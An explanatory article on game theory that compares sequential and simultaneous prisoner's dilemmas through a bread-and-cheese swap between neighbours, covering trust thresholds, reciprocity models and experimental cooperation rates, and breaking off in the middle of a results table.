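# Sequential and simultaneous prisoner's dilemmas, and the sequential game as a model of trust in social networks

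## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and what does it mean to move first?

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose either to cooperate, which helps the other player, or to defect, which withholds that help. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wanted to make their ideas accessible to psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them freedom in return for testifying against the other.

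Neither prisoner in the simultaneous game knows what the other has chosen. In many everyday dealings, though, one person acts first and the other sees this before responding. The first player in this sequential version has to decide whether to rely on the second, so economists and sociologists use it as a model of trust, including trust between members of the same social network.

### The game in numbers

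Suppose Nora bakes bread and her neighbour Omar makes cheese. Each is tired of their own product and values it at only 1. Each values the other's product at 3, and the two together, bread with cheese, at 5. They agree to swap by leaving a parcel on each other's doorstep before dawn. Nobody will enforce the agreement, so each can either leave the parcel (cooperate) or keep it (defect). A payoff table lists what each of them gets from every combination, with Nora's payoff first:

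| | Omar cooperates | Omar defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Nora defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Of these payoffs, R (3) is the reward for mutual cooperation, P (1) is the punishment for mutual defection, T (5) is the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and S (0) is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers often add the condition that R is at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two neighbours who swap every week do better by always cooperating than by taking turns cheating each other.

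If Omar leaves his cheese, Nora gets 5 by keeping her bread and 3 by giving it. If he keeps his cheese, she gets 1 by keeping her bread and 0 by giving it. Keeping is better in both cases, so it is her dominant choice, and the same is true for Omar. The result, mutual defection, is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either neighbour could move from 3 to 5 by keeping the parcel.

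A payoff, strictly, measures how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, but experimenters can only set amounts of money. Omar might prefer getting 3 honestly to getting 5 dishonestly, in which case the money has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but his preferences do not. Much of the dispute over what experiments show is about this difference between money and preferences.

The argument also assumes that the neighbours play once and nothing follows, which game theorists call a one-shot game. In a repeated game, the same two people meet again, remember what happened, and can respond in a later round if the other cheats. The discount factor is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. In experiments, it is usually the probability that another round follows.

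### What the second mover knows

In the sequential version, Nora chooses in the evening whether to deliver, and Omar chooses in the morning, after seeing whether anything is on his doorstep. A payoff table doesn't show the order of moves, so game theorists draw a tree. It starts at Nora's choice and splits into two branches, "cooperate" and "defect". At the end of each branch Omar makes the same choice, so the tree has four endings, with the same four pairs of payoffs as the table.

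Omar's payoffs stay the same when he moves second, but he can now base his choice on Nora's. When he chose without knowing her move, he could only give or keep. Now he can plan a response to each of her possible choices, and a complete plan of this kind is called a strategy. He has four: always give, always keep, do what Nora did, or do the opposite. A player who does what the other player did, even in a game played once, is called a reciprocator. Nora has to consider which strategy Omar is likely to follow before she chooses. Reasoning from the last move back to the first in this way is called backward induction.

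Whether a game is simultaneous depends on what the players know when they choose, not on when they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that plan marketing campaigns, one of which commits itself months before the other. If neither learns the other's plan before settling its own, the game is simultaneous. Likewise, if Nora delivers in the evening but Omar must decide before he can look outside, he chooses without knowing her move, like the prisoner in the cell. In the game tree, an oval around his two decision points shows that he cannot tell which one he has reached.

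Researchers have used "sequential", or similar words, for three different arrangements. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma proper, the second mover sees the first mover's choice and then responds, which ends the round.

Biologists more often study people or animals who take turns over many rounds. Their alternating game covers cases such as asking for favours, or vampire bats that give blood to a hungry companion. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, treat each act as a separate gift, in which the giver loses an amount *c* and the recipient gains a larger amount *b*, whatever the recipient did before or does afterwards. In the bread and cheese example, the giver's loss depends on what the other player does. Nora loses 2 by giving if Omar also gives (5 minus 3) but only 1 if he does not (1 minus 0), because the two foods are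 worth more together. The alternating game also has no fixed second mover who acts last, since each act responds to the previous one and can be answered by the next. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, name a leader and a follower in each round, but the leader still chooses again after the follower's last choice.

It can be hard to tell which model suits a given case. Park and colleagues class sticklebacks that approach a predator in pairs as an alternating case, while Balabanova and colleagues give the same fish as a well-known example of simultaneous choice. The answer presumably depends on what one fish can see of the other before it commits.

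In the remaining arrangement, one player moves later but without seeing the earlier move. In theory this is the same as the simultaneous game, since Omar's answer cannot depend on a choice he cannot see. Actual players sometimes behave as if it could. In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez used the term virtual observability for the idea that knowing someone has already moved feels a little like having watched them do it. The clearest effects come from coordination games, in which the players want to match each other but may disagree on how. In these games, just knowing who went first tends to bring both players to the outcome that the earlier mover prefers.

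In games with a single equilibrium, like the prisoner's dilemma, the evidence on whether the order of hidden moves affects play is mixed. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, had the same participants play two such games once in each order, with every move hidden. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where two people each name a sum and the lower claimant earns a bonus at the other's expense, 37 per cent of first movers made the equilibrium claim, against 15 per cent of second movers. In a version of the trust game, the order made no difference. Their review of earlier work reports no timing effect in games that dominance reasoning alone can solve, a class that includes the prisoner's dilemma. It also reports support for the idea that people cooperate more in group versions of the dilemma when they choose at the same moment. This evidence is too weak to change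 the usual classification of a prisoner's dilemma with a hidden first move as simultaneous.

### Hume's two farmers

David Hume described the first mover's problem long before game theory, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two neighbours have cornfields, one ripe today and the other ripe tomorrow, and both would profit from working together on each. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first and trust his neighbour to return the favour. He has no kindness for his neighbour, expects none from him, and does not think he can rely on his gratitude. So he does not help, his neighbour treats him the same way, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

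The exchange never starts, though neither farmer has cheated anyone, because the first mover foresees that the second would take the help and not repay it. Hume also explained why this situation is so common. The two sides of an exchange often cannot be completed at the same instant, so one party has to remain in uncertainty. The problem can arise with goods as well as labour, since nobody can hand over a house twenty leagues away, or ten bushels of corn not yet measured out, at the moment of agreeing to sell.

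Paying before delivery is an everyday modern example of a sequential prisoner's dilemma. When a car buyer pays while the seller still holds the title, the seller knows the buyer has paid before deciding whether to hand it over. A lender also moves first, but waits longer for the other side to act. If the lender refuses, however, the borrower has nothing to decide. This makes a loan closer to the trust game, in which the first mover may entrust something to the second, who then returns part of it or keeps it all.

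Hume thought people could escape this outcome through two remedies that the farmers, as he first describes them, lack. People learn to do services for others without any real kindness, because they expect a return from someone who wants the exchange to continue. They also invented the promise, which on his account exposes whoever breaks it to "the penalty of never being trusted again". Both remedies work by adding future interactions to the game, and the second also needs other people to hear of the broken promise, or at least the victim to remember it.

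### How experimenters run the game

A laboratory version replaces the harvest with money. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, ran a typical experiment online with 138 participants in the United States. Participants had to pass control questions before the experimenters paired them, and they answered questions about the payoffs before each of eight games. In one game T, R, P and S were 600, 500, 200 and 90. The screen labelled the options A and B, since the word "cooperate" might suggest what a decent person would do. Nobody learned a partner's choices until the end, so that experience in one game could not influence choices in the next. The computer then randomly selected one game for payment and decided at random who had been the first mover. Since any choice could affect their payment, participants had a reason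 to take every choice seriously.

Every participant in that experiment chose in both roles. As second mover, each stated what they would do if the first mover cooperated and what they would do if the first mover defected. This is called the strategy method. In the alternative, direct response, the second mover sees the first mover's actual choice and replies to it once. Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967 in a more elaborate form, in which people first played the game directly, then wrote out complete strategies, which they could revise after discussion. In the short form now in use, participants give only the conditional answers.

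The strategy method can yield more data than direct response. In an example from Brandts and Charness (2011), *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, 66 pairs played a game in which only five first movers passed the decision on to their partner. Direct response would have yielded five observations of what partners do, while the strategy method yielded 66. The strategy method also records how each person would respond to every possible first move, so an experimenter can tell a reciprocator from someone who always cooperates, even though both cooperate after a cooperative first move.

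People may respond differently to a hypothetical move than to a real one. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the strategy method with direct responses, of which 16 showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine were mixed. Both of the sequential prisoner's dilemmas in their survey were among the 16. In a simplified trust game, one of the exceptions, second movers returned an average of 12.6 units when they knew the money had arrived, but only 7.4 under the strategy method. People also tended to choose much milder punishments when they decided in advance.

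Chen and Roel (2019), in their preregistered plan *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, described two ways the strategy method might distort replies. Second movers who expect a selfish partner may not think through each case separately, and so may fail to reward even a kind move. Selfish second movers may choose a generous reply to a move they think unlikely, because they can look generous without expecting to carry it out. In the experiment, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), more than 8,000 participants played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small bargaining game. Second movers showed about the same tendency to reward cooperation under both methods. Fewer of them cooperated with a defector under the strategy method, which the authors interpret as fewer mistakes. The strategy method therefore seems to do little to distort replies to cooperation, which matter most to a first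 mover.

Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, point out that the two methods are equivalent in monetary terms but may not be in terms of what people care about. According to *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (2021), strategy-method answers can't be compared straightforwardly with simultaneous choices, because the method can itself shift beliefs and behaviour. An experimenter who compares strategy-method second movers with players in a simultaneous game has changed both what the players know and how they are asked to choose.

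## How does the order of moves change what players should do?

If Nora and Omar care only about their own payoffs, both keep their food whether or not one of them delivers first. The order does change the reasoning that leads to this result and how much Nora has to know about Omar. These differences matter a good deal once some people in Omar's position are willing to return a favour.

### Two players who want only money

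Backward induction begins with Omar in the morning. If he finds bread on his doorstep, he gets 3 by giving his cheese and 5 by keeping it, so he keeps it. If he finds nothing, he gets 0 by giving his cheese and 1 by keeping it, so he still keeps it. Nora can work this out the evening before. She will get 0 by giving her bread and 1 by keeping it, so she keeps it. They each get 1.

In the simultaneous game Nora could reach the same decision without thinking about Omar, because keeping her bread gives her a higher payoff whatever he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each player in that game needs to know only their own payoffs. In the sequential game Nora also needs to know Omar's payoffs and be confident that he will act on them. If she is wrong about him, keeping her bread may be a mistake.

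A table of Nora's two choices against Omar's four plans makes the difference visible. Nora's payoff again comes first.

| | Omar always gives | Omar always keeps | Omar imitates | Omar does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nora gives** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Nora keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Nora no longer has a dominant choice. Keeping is better for her in three of the columns, but if Omar imitates, she gets 3 by giving and only 1 by keeping.

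Omar's best plan is still to keep no matter what Nora does, but it no longer beats every other plan in every case. If Nora gives, always keeping earns him 5, the same as doing the opposite of her move. If she keeps, it earns him 1, the same as imitating her. Always keeping is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it never does worse than another plan and sometimes does better. The Stanford Encyclopedia's statement that neither player has a dominant move is true only if "dominant" means strictly better in every case.

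Of the eight cells, only the one where Nora keeps and Omar always keeps is an equilibrium. In every other cell, at least one of them could gain by switching. If Nora gives and Omar imitates, for instance, Omar could get 5 by keeping instead. The equilibrium is weak, because Omar could switch to imitating without losing anything as long as Nora keeps. If players can also choose at random, there are further equilibria in which Omar imitates with some probability of up to one third, but Nora keeps her bread in all of them, so the outcome is the same. Backward induction rules these out because they require Omar to be willing to give up 2 units if Nora gives, which she never does in these equilibria.

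The result also holds if neither player knows in advance who will go first. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version in which each player writes down a first move and one of the four plans, and a referee then assigns the roles at random. Each player has eight possible combinations, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect as first mover and always defect as second mover. The experiment by Gächter and colleagues, in which every participant chose for both roles, had this form.

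### The stag hunt and the binding promise

Moving in sequence does solve a related problem, the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3, whatever the other does. If both choose the stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who chooses it alone gets nothing.

When the hunters choose simultaneously, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Hunting stag is better only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to hunt stag too. If one hunter goes first and the other sees his choice, this uncertainty disappears. Once the first sets out for the stag, the second gets 4 by joining him and 3 by hunting hare, so he joins. The first hunter can foresee this, so he sets out for the stag.

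A visible first move removes strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the other player will do even when the rules and payoffs are known, but it does not reduce any temptation to cheat. In the stag hunt, R is higher than T, so the second hunter has no reason to betray the first. In the prisoner's dilemma, T is higher than R, so once Omar knows that Nora has given her bread, he also knows that he can get 5 by cheating her.

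A binding promise would remove Omar's temptation to keep his cheese. Suppose he leaves it with another neighbour in the evening, with instructions to deliver it to Nora only if her bread arrives. Nora now gets 3 by giving and 1 by keeping, so she gives, and Omar ends up with 3 instead of 1 because he gave up his freedom to decide in the morning. The delivery must be conditional, because if he told the neighbour to deliver the cheese regardless, Nora would keep her bread and collect 5. A forfeit would also work if Omar lost more than 2 units (T − R) by keeping his cheese after receiving the bread. A promise from Nora would not help, because Omar would be tempted to keep his cheese even if he were sure of getting her bread.

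Nigel Howard, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia credits as probably the first to study conditional strategies systematically, built games in which one player picks a rule for responding and the other responds to that rule. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium. Omar's rule is to imitate Nora, and Nora gives if that is his rule and keeps otherwise. But announcing a rule is weaker than being bound by it, because Nora has to believe that Omar will follow the rule in the morning, when breaking it would earn him 2 more.

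### What the first mover has to believe

Now suppose that some people in Omar's position would return the bread's value even though nothing binds them. Nora still wants only money. Let *q* be the probability, as she sees it, that Omar gives if she gives, and suppose for the moment that nobody gives to a neighbour who has kept her bread. If Nora keeps, she gets P. If she gives, she gets R with probability *q* and S otherwise. Giving is better when

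*q*R + (1 − *q*)S > P, or *q* > (P − S)/(R − S).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. In the example it is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0), or one third. Compared with not giving, Nora loses 1 unit if she gives and Omar cheats, and gains 2 if he gives too, so she needs the chance that he gives to be better than one in three. The temptation payoff T does not appear in the formula. It matters to Nora only because a higher T gives Omar more reason to cheat, which should lower her estimate of *q*.

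Some second movers also cooperate after a defection, and they make defecting more attractive. If *u* is the probability that Omar gives even though Nora kept, then keeping earns her *u*T + (1 − *u*)P, and the condition becomes

*q* > [(P − S) + *u*(T − P)]/(R − S).

In the bread and cheese game this is *q* > (1 + 4*u*)/3. If a tenth of second movers would give to someone who kept, the threshold rises from 33 to 47 per cent, and if half of them would, no value of *q* is high enough. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, state the same condition for a game with payoffs of 8, 6, 2 and 0 euros, where the rate of cooperation after cooperation must exceed the rate after defection by at least a third.

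The correction can reverse the advice. In *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2017) found that, of 96 students in Zurich, 9 per cent always cooperated as second movers, 38 per cent imitated the first mover, 6 per cent did the opposite and 47 per cent always defected. That makes *q* 47 per cent and *u* 16 per cent. If Omar came from a population with these shares, Nora would expect 1.41 from giving and 1.64 from keeping, so she should keep her bread even though *q* is well above one third. Their game had different payoffs, so this is only an illustration and doesn't show how students would swap bread for cheese.

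The same formula shows why a selfish Nora keeps in the simultaneous game, whatever she believes about Omar. He cannot see her choice, so he is equally likely to give whether she gives or keeps, and *q* equals *u*. Giving lowers her payoff by 2 units if he gives and by 1 if he does not, or by 1 + *q* on average, so the more confident she is that he will give, the more she expects to lose by giving. In the sequential game, a selfish Nora can still give, because her choice affects his.

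### A population with some reciprocators

Nora usually cannot tell what sort of person Omar is. Game theorists call this incomplete information, meaning that each player knows their own preferences but has only probabilities for the other's. Bolle and Ockenfels (1990) analyzed the dilemma this way in *Prisoners' Dilemma as a game with incomplete information*, which Dhaene and Bouckaert cite for the one-shot sequential game. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) applies the idea to both the simultaneous and sequential games, played over a fixed number of rounds by players who do not know how much their partner values mutual cooperation.

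Suppose that some people are selfish and that the rest, the reciprocators, feel bad about exploiting a cooperator, which reduces their payoff by 4 units. A reciprocator who keeps while the other gives receives 5 but values it at only 1, which is worse than the 3 from both giving. If the other keeps, the reciprocator keeps too, since 1 is better than 0. So although the money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators have the preferences of players in a stag hunt. In *The Social Exchange Heuristic*, Yamagishi, Terai and colleagues (2007) believe that most people approach the dilemma this way, as what they call an assurance game.

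Suppose 60 per cent of the population are reciprocators, and everybody knows this share but not who the reciprocators are. In the sequential game, a first mover who gives expects 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and one who keeps gets 1, because nobody gives to a first mover who kept. Selfish first movers and reciprocators face the same payoffs, since neither can exploit a second mover by keeping. All first movers therefore give, and 60 per cent of pairs reach mutual cooperation. In the other 40 per cent, a selfish second mover keeps and gets 5. First movers earn 1.8 on average and second movers 3.8.

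In the simultaneous game, selfish players always keep, but a reciprocator's best move depends on what they expect others to do. A reciprocator who expects a share *x* of partners to give gets 3*x* on average by giving. Keeping is worth 1 to them whatever the partner does, because they dislike getting 5 by keeping against a giver and value it at only 1. So reciprocators give only if they expect more than a third of partners to give. If they expect this, they all give, and the expectation is correct because 60 per cent of players cooperate. If they expect nobody to give, nobody does, so that expectation is correct too. There is also an equilibrium in which exactly a third of players give, but any slight change in expectations moves play to one of the other two. Even when all the reciprocators give, both players cooperate in only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of pairs.

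| With 60% reciprocators | Both cooperate | One exploits the other | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential game | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Simultaneous game, reciprocators hopeful | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Simultaneous game, reciprocators pessimistic | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Moving in sequence eliminates the pessimistic equilibrium for two reasons. Selfish people cooperate when they move first, which they would never do in the simultaneous game, and reciprocators who move second no longer have to guess what the other player chose.

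With only 30 per cent reciprocators, a first mover who gives expects 0.9, less than the 1 from keeping, so everyone keeps. In the simultaneous game, a reciprocator can expect at most 30 per cent of partners to give, which is also too few to make giving worthwhile. Both orders end in defection, so making the first move visible doesn't help when so few people would reciprocate.

Both games have a threshold of one third only because exploiting a cooperator lowers a reciprocator's payoff by 4. If it lowered the payoff by only 3, from 5 to 2, reciprocators would still return cooperation as second movers, so first movers would still need a one-third probability of meeting a reciprocator. In the simultaneous game, however, reciprocators would cooperate only if they expected more than half of their partners to cooperate. With 40 per cent reciprocators, every first mover would then cooperate in the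 sequential game and nobody would in the simultaneous one.

The example also assumes that everyone knows the true share. Real first movers have to guess it, and if their guesses differ, some will give and others will not, even if they all want only money.

### Inequity aversion

The penalty of 4 for exploiting a cooperator is an assumption made for convenience. Economists have tried to derive such a penalty from more general preferences, most famously from a dislike of unequal outcomes. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt proposed that a person's utility in a two-player game is their own money, minus α for every unit by which the other is ahead, minus β for every unit by which they are ahead. They assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no greater than α. They also assumed that β is at least 0 and less than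 1, since a person with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead.

If Nora has given her bread and Omar keeps his cheese, he gets 5 and she gets 0, so his utility is 5 − 5β. If he gives, both get 3 and his utility is 3, so he prefers to give if β is greater than 0.4. If Nora kept her bread, he keeps his cheese, because giving it would leave him with 0 and put him 5 units behind her. A sufficiently inequity-averse Omar therefore behaves exactly like a reciprocator, although he only dislikes being far ahead and has no interest in reciprocating.

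In general β has to exceed (T − R)/(T − S), so whether a player reciprocates depends partly on the payoffs. Someone with a β of 0.45 returns cooperation when T is 5 but not when T is 6. This fits the results of Baader, Gächter and colleagues in *Social preferences and the variability of conditional cooperation*, where most second movers cooperated conditionally in some of the eight versions of the game and defected in others.

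Fehr and Schmidt compared the two orders. In the simultaneous game, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players are averse enough to being ahead. If just one of them is, both defect. In the sequential game, even a purely selfish first mover has reason to cooperate if the second mover is averse enough to being ahead. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) makes the wider point that even a minority of fair-minded people can give selfish people strong reasons to cooperate. In the bread and cheese game, that minority must be larger than a third to have this effect.

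A less appealing consequence of the model is that a first mover who dislikes falling behind may keep when one who cares only about money would give. To match the results of bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6, which would make them reciprocators in the bread and cheese game. The rest have a β of 0.25 or 0. A first mover who cares only about money expects 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, from giving, and so gives. But a first mover with an α of only 0.5 loses a further 2.5 when a neighbour cheats her, because she ends up 5 units behind. For her, giving is worth 1.2 − 0.6 × 2.5, or −0.3, so she keeps.

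In their assumed population, then, only the 30 per cent who care nothing about fairness would cooperate first, and everyone who could be relied on to return cooperation would refuse to offer it. But Miettinen and colleagues note that in experiments, people who return cooperation tend to be more likely to cooperate first. Different beliefs about other people may explain this, so the finding does not settle whether the model is right about second movers.

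### Sequential reciprocity

An inequity-averse Omar would also give his cheese if Nora's brother had left the bread without asking her, because he cares only about who has what. Many people would find this strange. *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2004) presents a model in which Omar responds to what Nora meant to do for him. If she had no choice about the bread, the model treats her as neither kind nor unkind.

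In the model, Nora's kindness to Omar is the payoff she expects him to get from her choice, minus the midpoint between the most and the least she could have given him. Omar's utility is his money plus Y × (his kindness to Nora) × (her kindness to him), where Y measures how much he cares about reciprocity. The product is positive when both are kind or both are unkind, so returning either kindness or unkindness adds to his utility.

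If Nora kept her bread, she was unkind on any reading, since Omar would have done better had she given it. Money and reciprocity both tell him to keep his cheese. If she gave it, the calculation depends on what Omar thinks she expected of him:

- If she was sure that he would give in return, she expected him to end up with 3. Keeping her bread would have left him with 1, so the midpoint is 2 and her kindness is 1.
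- If she was sure that he would cheat her, she expected him to end up with 5. The midpoint is then 3 and her kindness is 2.

Omar can leave Nora with 3 or 0. The midpoint is 1.5, so his kindness is 1.5 if he gives and −1.5 if he keeps. If he believes that she expected him to give, giving is worth 3 + 1.5Y and keeping is worth 5 − 1.5Y, so he gives if Y is above two thirds. If he believes that she expected him to keep, giving is worth 3 + 3Y and keeping is worth 5 − 3Y, so he gives if Y is above one third. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's example has different payoffs and thresholds of 1 and 0.5, but the calculation is the same.

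When Omar's Y is between one third and two thirds, his choice depends on what Nora expects. If she expects him to give his cheese in return, her gift looks to him like an ordinary trade, and he keeps his cheese. If she expects him to keep it, her gift looks generous, and he gives his. Neither expectation can be correct, so in equilibrium he gives with a probability between zero and one. When Y is 0.5, that probability is two thirds. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to interpret it as the share of people who give, rather than as one person choosing at random.

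The model depends on Omar revising his opinion of Nora when he sees what she did. An earlier theory of reciprocity, which the economist Matthew Rabin published in 1993 for games without an order of moves, allows an equilibrium in which the second mover would cooperate even after a defection. The defection never happens in that equilibrium, so the theory does not require the second mover to respond sensibly to it. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger require a best response after every possible first move, and once Omar has found an empty doorstep, he cannot go on believing that Nora is kind.

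Their model does allow Nora an odd kind of distrust. Suppose Omar is certain to imitate her. If Nora thinks he expects her bread, his plan looks kind and she gives. But she may think he expects nothing, and therefore expects to keep his cheese. His plan then looks unkind, and if her own Y is above one half, she would rather be unkind in return than earn 3 instead of 1. So she keeps her bread, and his expectation proves correct. It is hard to picture Nora holding this grudge against someone she knows would repay her, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger call the cooperative equilibrium intuitively the most plausible. Their model also assumes that everyone knows how much the others care about reciprocity, a restriction that Sohn and Wu have since removed in *Reciprocity with Uncertainty About Others*.

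### Players who think alike

Some philosophers defend cooperation in the simultaneous game without assuming that the players care about fairness. If Omar were an exact copy of Nora, they would always make the same choice. Both would get 3 or both would get 1, so Nora should give. The argument also works for people who are merely similar. If the chance that they choose alike is *c*, giving brings Nora 3*c* on average and keeping brings her 5 − 4*c*, so giving is better when *c* is above five sevenths, or about 71 per cent.

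Critics reply that Nora's choice does not cause Omar's, and that whatever he does, she gets more by keeping. Which side is right depends on whether a rational person should treat her own choice as evidence about the other's (evidential decision theory) or consider only what her choice causes (causal decision theory). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both views still have committed supporters. It adds that real twins cooperate with each other more than strangers do, though nothing suggests that this reasoning is why.

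Once Omar has seen the bread on his doorstep, the argument no longer applies to him, because he knows what Nora did and his own choice gives him no further evidence about it. Under both theories, he should take 5 over 3 if money is all he wants. This would be true even if he were her copy. She decided in the evening without knowing what he would do, while he decides in the morning knowing what she did, and identical people can act differently in different situations.

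The theories also agree about what Nora, who moves first, should do, but for a different reason. In the simultaneous game, an evidential decision theorist compares her payoffs using *q*, the probability that Omar gives if she gives, and *u*, the probability that he gives if she keeps. A first mover needs the same two probabilities, and because Omar responds to Nora's move in the sequential game, a causal decision theorist uses them too.

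Similarity can still help Nora predict what Omar will do. If she thinks he is like her, she can ask herself what she would do if she found the cheese on her own doorstep. If she would keep her bread, their similarity is a reason not to give. Participants in the experiment by Miettinen and colleagues seem to have reasoned somewhat like this, since they tended to believe that others behaved as they did.

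The original argument applies again if both players must commit to complete plans before either has seen anything, as in the version with the referee. Two exact copies would write down the same plan. Whichever roles the referee assigns, each gets 3 if that plan is to cooperate when moving first and imitate when moving second, and 1 if it is to defect in both roles. An evidential decision theorist would choose the cooperative plan and a causal one would not, as in the simultaneous game. Experiments that use the strategy method also have participants commit to complete plans in advance.

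## Do people cooperate more when one player moves first?

Theory predicts more cooperation when one player moves first, provided enough people return cooperation. Researchers have tested this by comparing one-shot sequential and simultaneous games between strangers, with the same payoffs. First movers usually cooperate more often than simultaneous players, and pairs usually reach mutual cooperation more often in the sequential game. The average cooperation rate across first and second movers is higher than in the simultaneous game in some experiments and lower in others.

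### What to count

Suppose half of all players cooperate in a simultaneous game. In the sequential game, suppose 60 per cent of first movers cooperate, 60 per cent of second movers return cooperation, and nobody cooperates with a defector. First movers then cooperate ten percentage points more often than simultaneous players. Mutual cooperation is also more common, at 36 per cent of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) compared with 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). But only 36 per cent of second movers cooperate, since the rest either met a defector or exploited a cooperator. The average over both roles is 48 per cent, slightly less than in the simultaneous game.

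Let *s* be the share of simultaneous players who cooperate and *f* the share of first movers who do. As before, *q* is the share of second movers who cooperate after the first mover cooperates, and *u* is the share who cooperate after the first mover defects. The rate of mutual cooperation is *s*² in the simultaneous game, if the two strangers choose independently, and *fq* in the sequential game. The average cooperation rate is *s* in the simultaneous game and ½[*f* + *fq* + (1 − *f*)*u*] in the sequential game.

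If second movers never cooperate with a defector, average cooperation is higher in the sequential game only when the first movers' cooperation rate *f* is more than 2/(1 + *q*) times the simultaneous rate *s*, where *q* is the share of second movers who return cooperation. First movers must cooperate more than about 1.14 times as often as simultaneous players when *q* is 75 per cent, and more than about 1.44 times as often when it is 39 per cent.

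### The experiments

Watabe, Terai, Hayashi and Yamagishi (1996) made the earliest of these comparisons, running both the simultaneous and sequential games in Japan. *Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control* (Hayashi, Ostrom and colleagues, 1999) compared Japan and the United States. Cho and Choi studied Koreans in the same year, and Kiyonari, Tanida and Yamagishi studied another Japanese group in 2000.

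Readers usually find the rates from these four experiments in a summary by Yamagishi and colleagues. Yamagishi co-wrote three of the four papers. The summary gives four pairs of rates for first movers and simultaneous players but credits them to three papers, leaving out Watabe's. One pair, 83 and 56 per cent for Japanese participants, matches the 82.6 and 55.6 per cent that Hashimoto, Naganobu and colleagues (2025), in *Reluctance to initiate cooperation*, report for Watabe. The summary also credits Hayashi and colleagues with Watabe's figure of 88 per cent for Japanese second movers who answered defection with defection. Hayashi and colleagues probably used Watabe's participants as their Japanese comparison group. If so, the other Japanese pair, 59 and 38 per cent, comes from Kiyonari and colleagues.

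Hashimoto and colleagues repeated Watabe's comparison in two studies. In their game, each player has 500 yen and decides whether to give it to the partner, who receives double the amount. T, R, P and S are therefore 1,500, 1,000, 500 and 0 yen, and the trust threshold is one half. In Study 1, 76 Japanese undergraduates said what they would do if they were choosing simultaneously, first or second, with no money at stake. In Study 2, the researchers recruited people across Japan through an online panel, randomly assigned each to one of the three situations and paid them according to their decisions. They excluded 19 people who had not understood the game and analysed the remaining 161, whose average age was 43.8.

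*Prisoners and their dilemma* (Khadjavi and Lange, 2013) compared how 90 inmates of a women's prison in Vechta, north-western Germany, and 92 female students played the prisoner's dilemma, according to the extract in Improbable Research's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, with real prisoners* (2013). The payoffs T, R, P and S were 9, 7, 3 and 1 points, which the experimenters converted into euros. In the sequential game, each woman made a choice as first mover, then saw a randomly selected partner's choice and responded to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (2013).

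The most detailed data come from *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schneider and Shields, 2022), in which 150 students at a private university in California each saw six payoff tables. In the four small tables, T was 7 dollars, P was 2 and S was 1. R was 3, 4 or 6 dollars for both players, or 4 for one player and 6 for the other. The two large tables multiplied every payoff by five, with R at 20 dollars for both players, or 20 for one and 30 for the other. Every student played all six games with simultaneous moves, then as first mover and as second mover, where they chose a response to each possible first move. Nobody learned any result until the end, when the computer picked one game for payment. The students earned 22.44 dollars on average, including 7 dollars for taking part.

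The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in each position. For Schneider and Shields it covers only the four games in which both players had the same R.

| Experiment | Simultaneous players | First movers | Second movers after cooperation | Second movers after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watabe and colleagues, Japan | 56 | 83 | 75 | 12 |
| Hayashi and colleagues, United States | 36 | 56 | 61 | 0 |
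| Cho and Choi, Korea | 46 | 55 | 73 | 0 |
| Kiyonari and colleagues, Japan | 38 | 59 | 62 | – |
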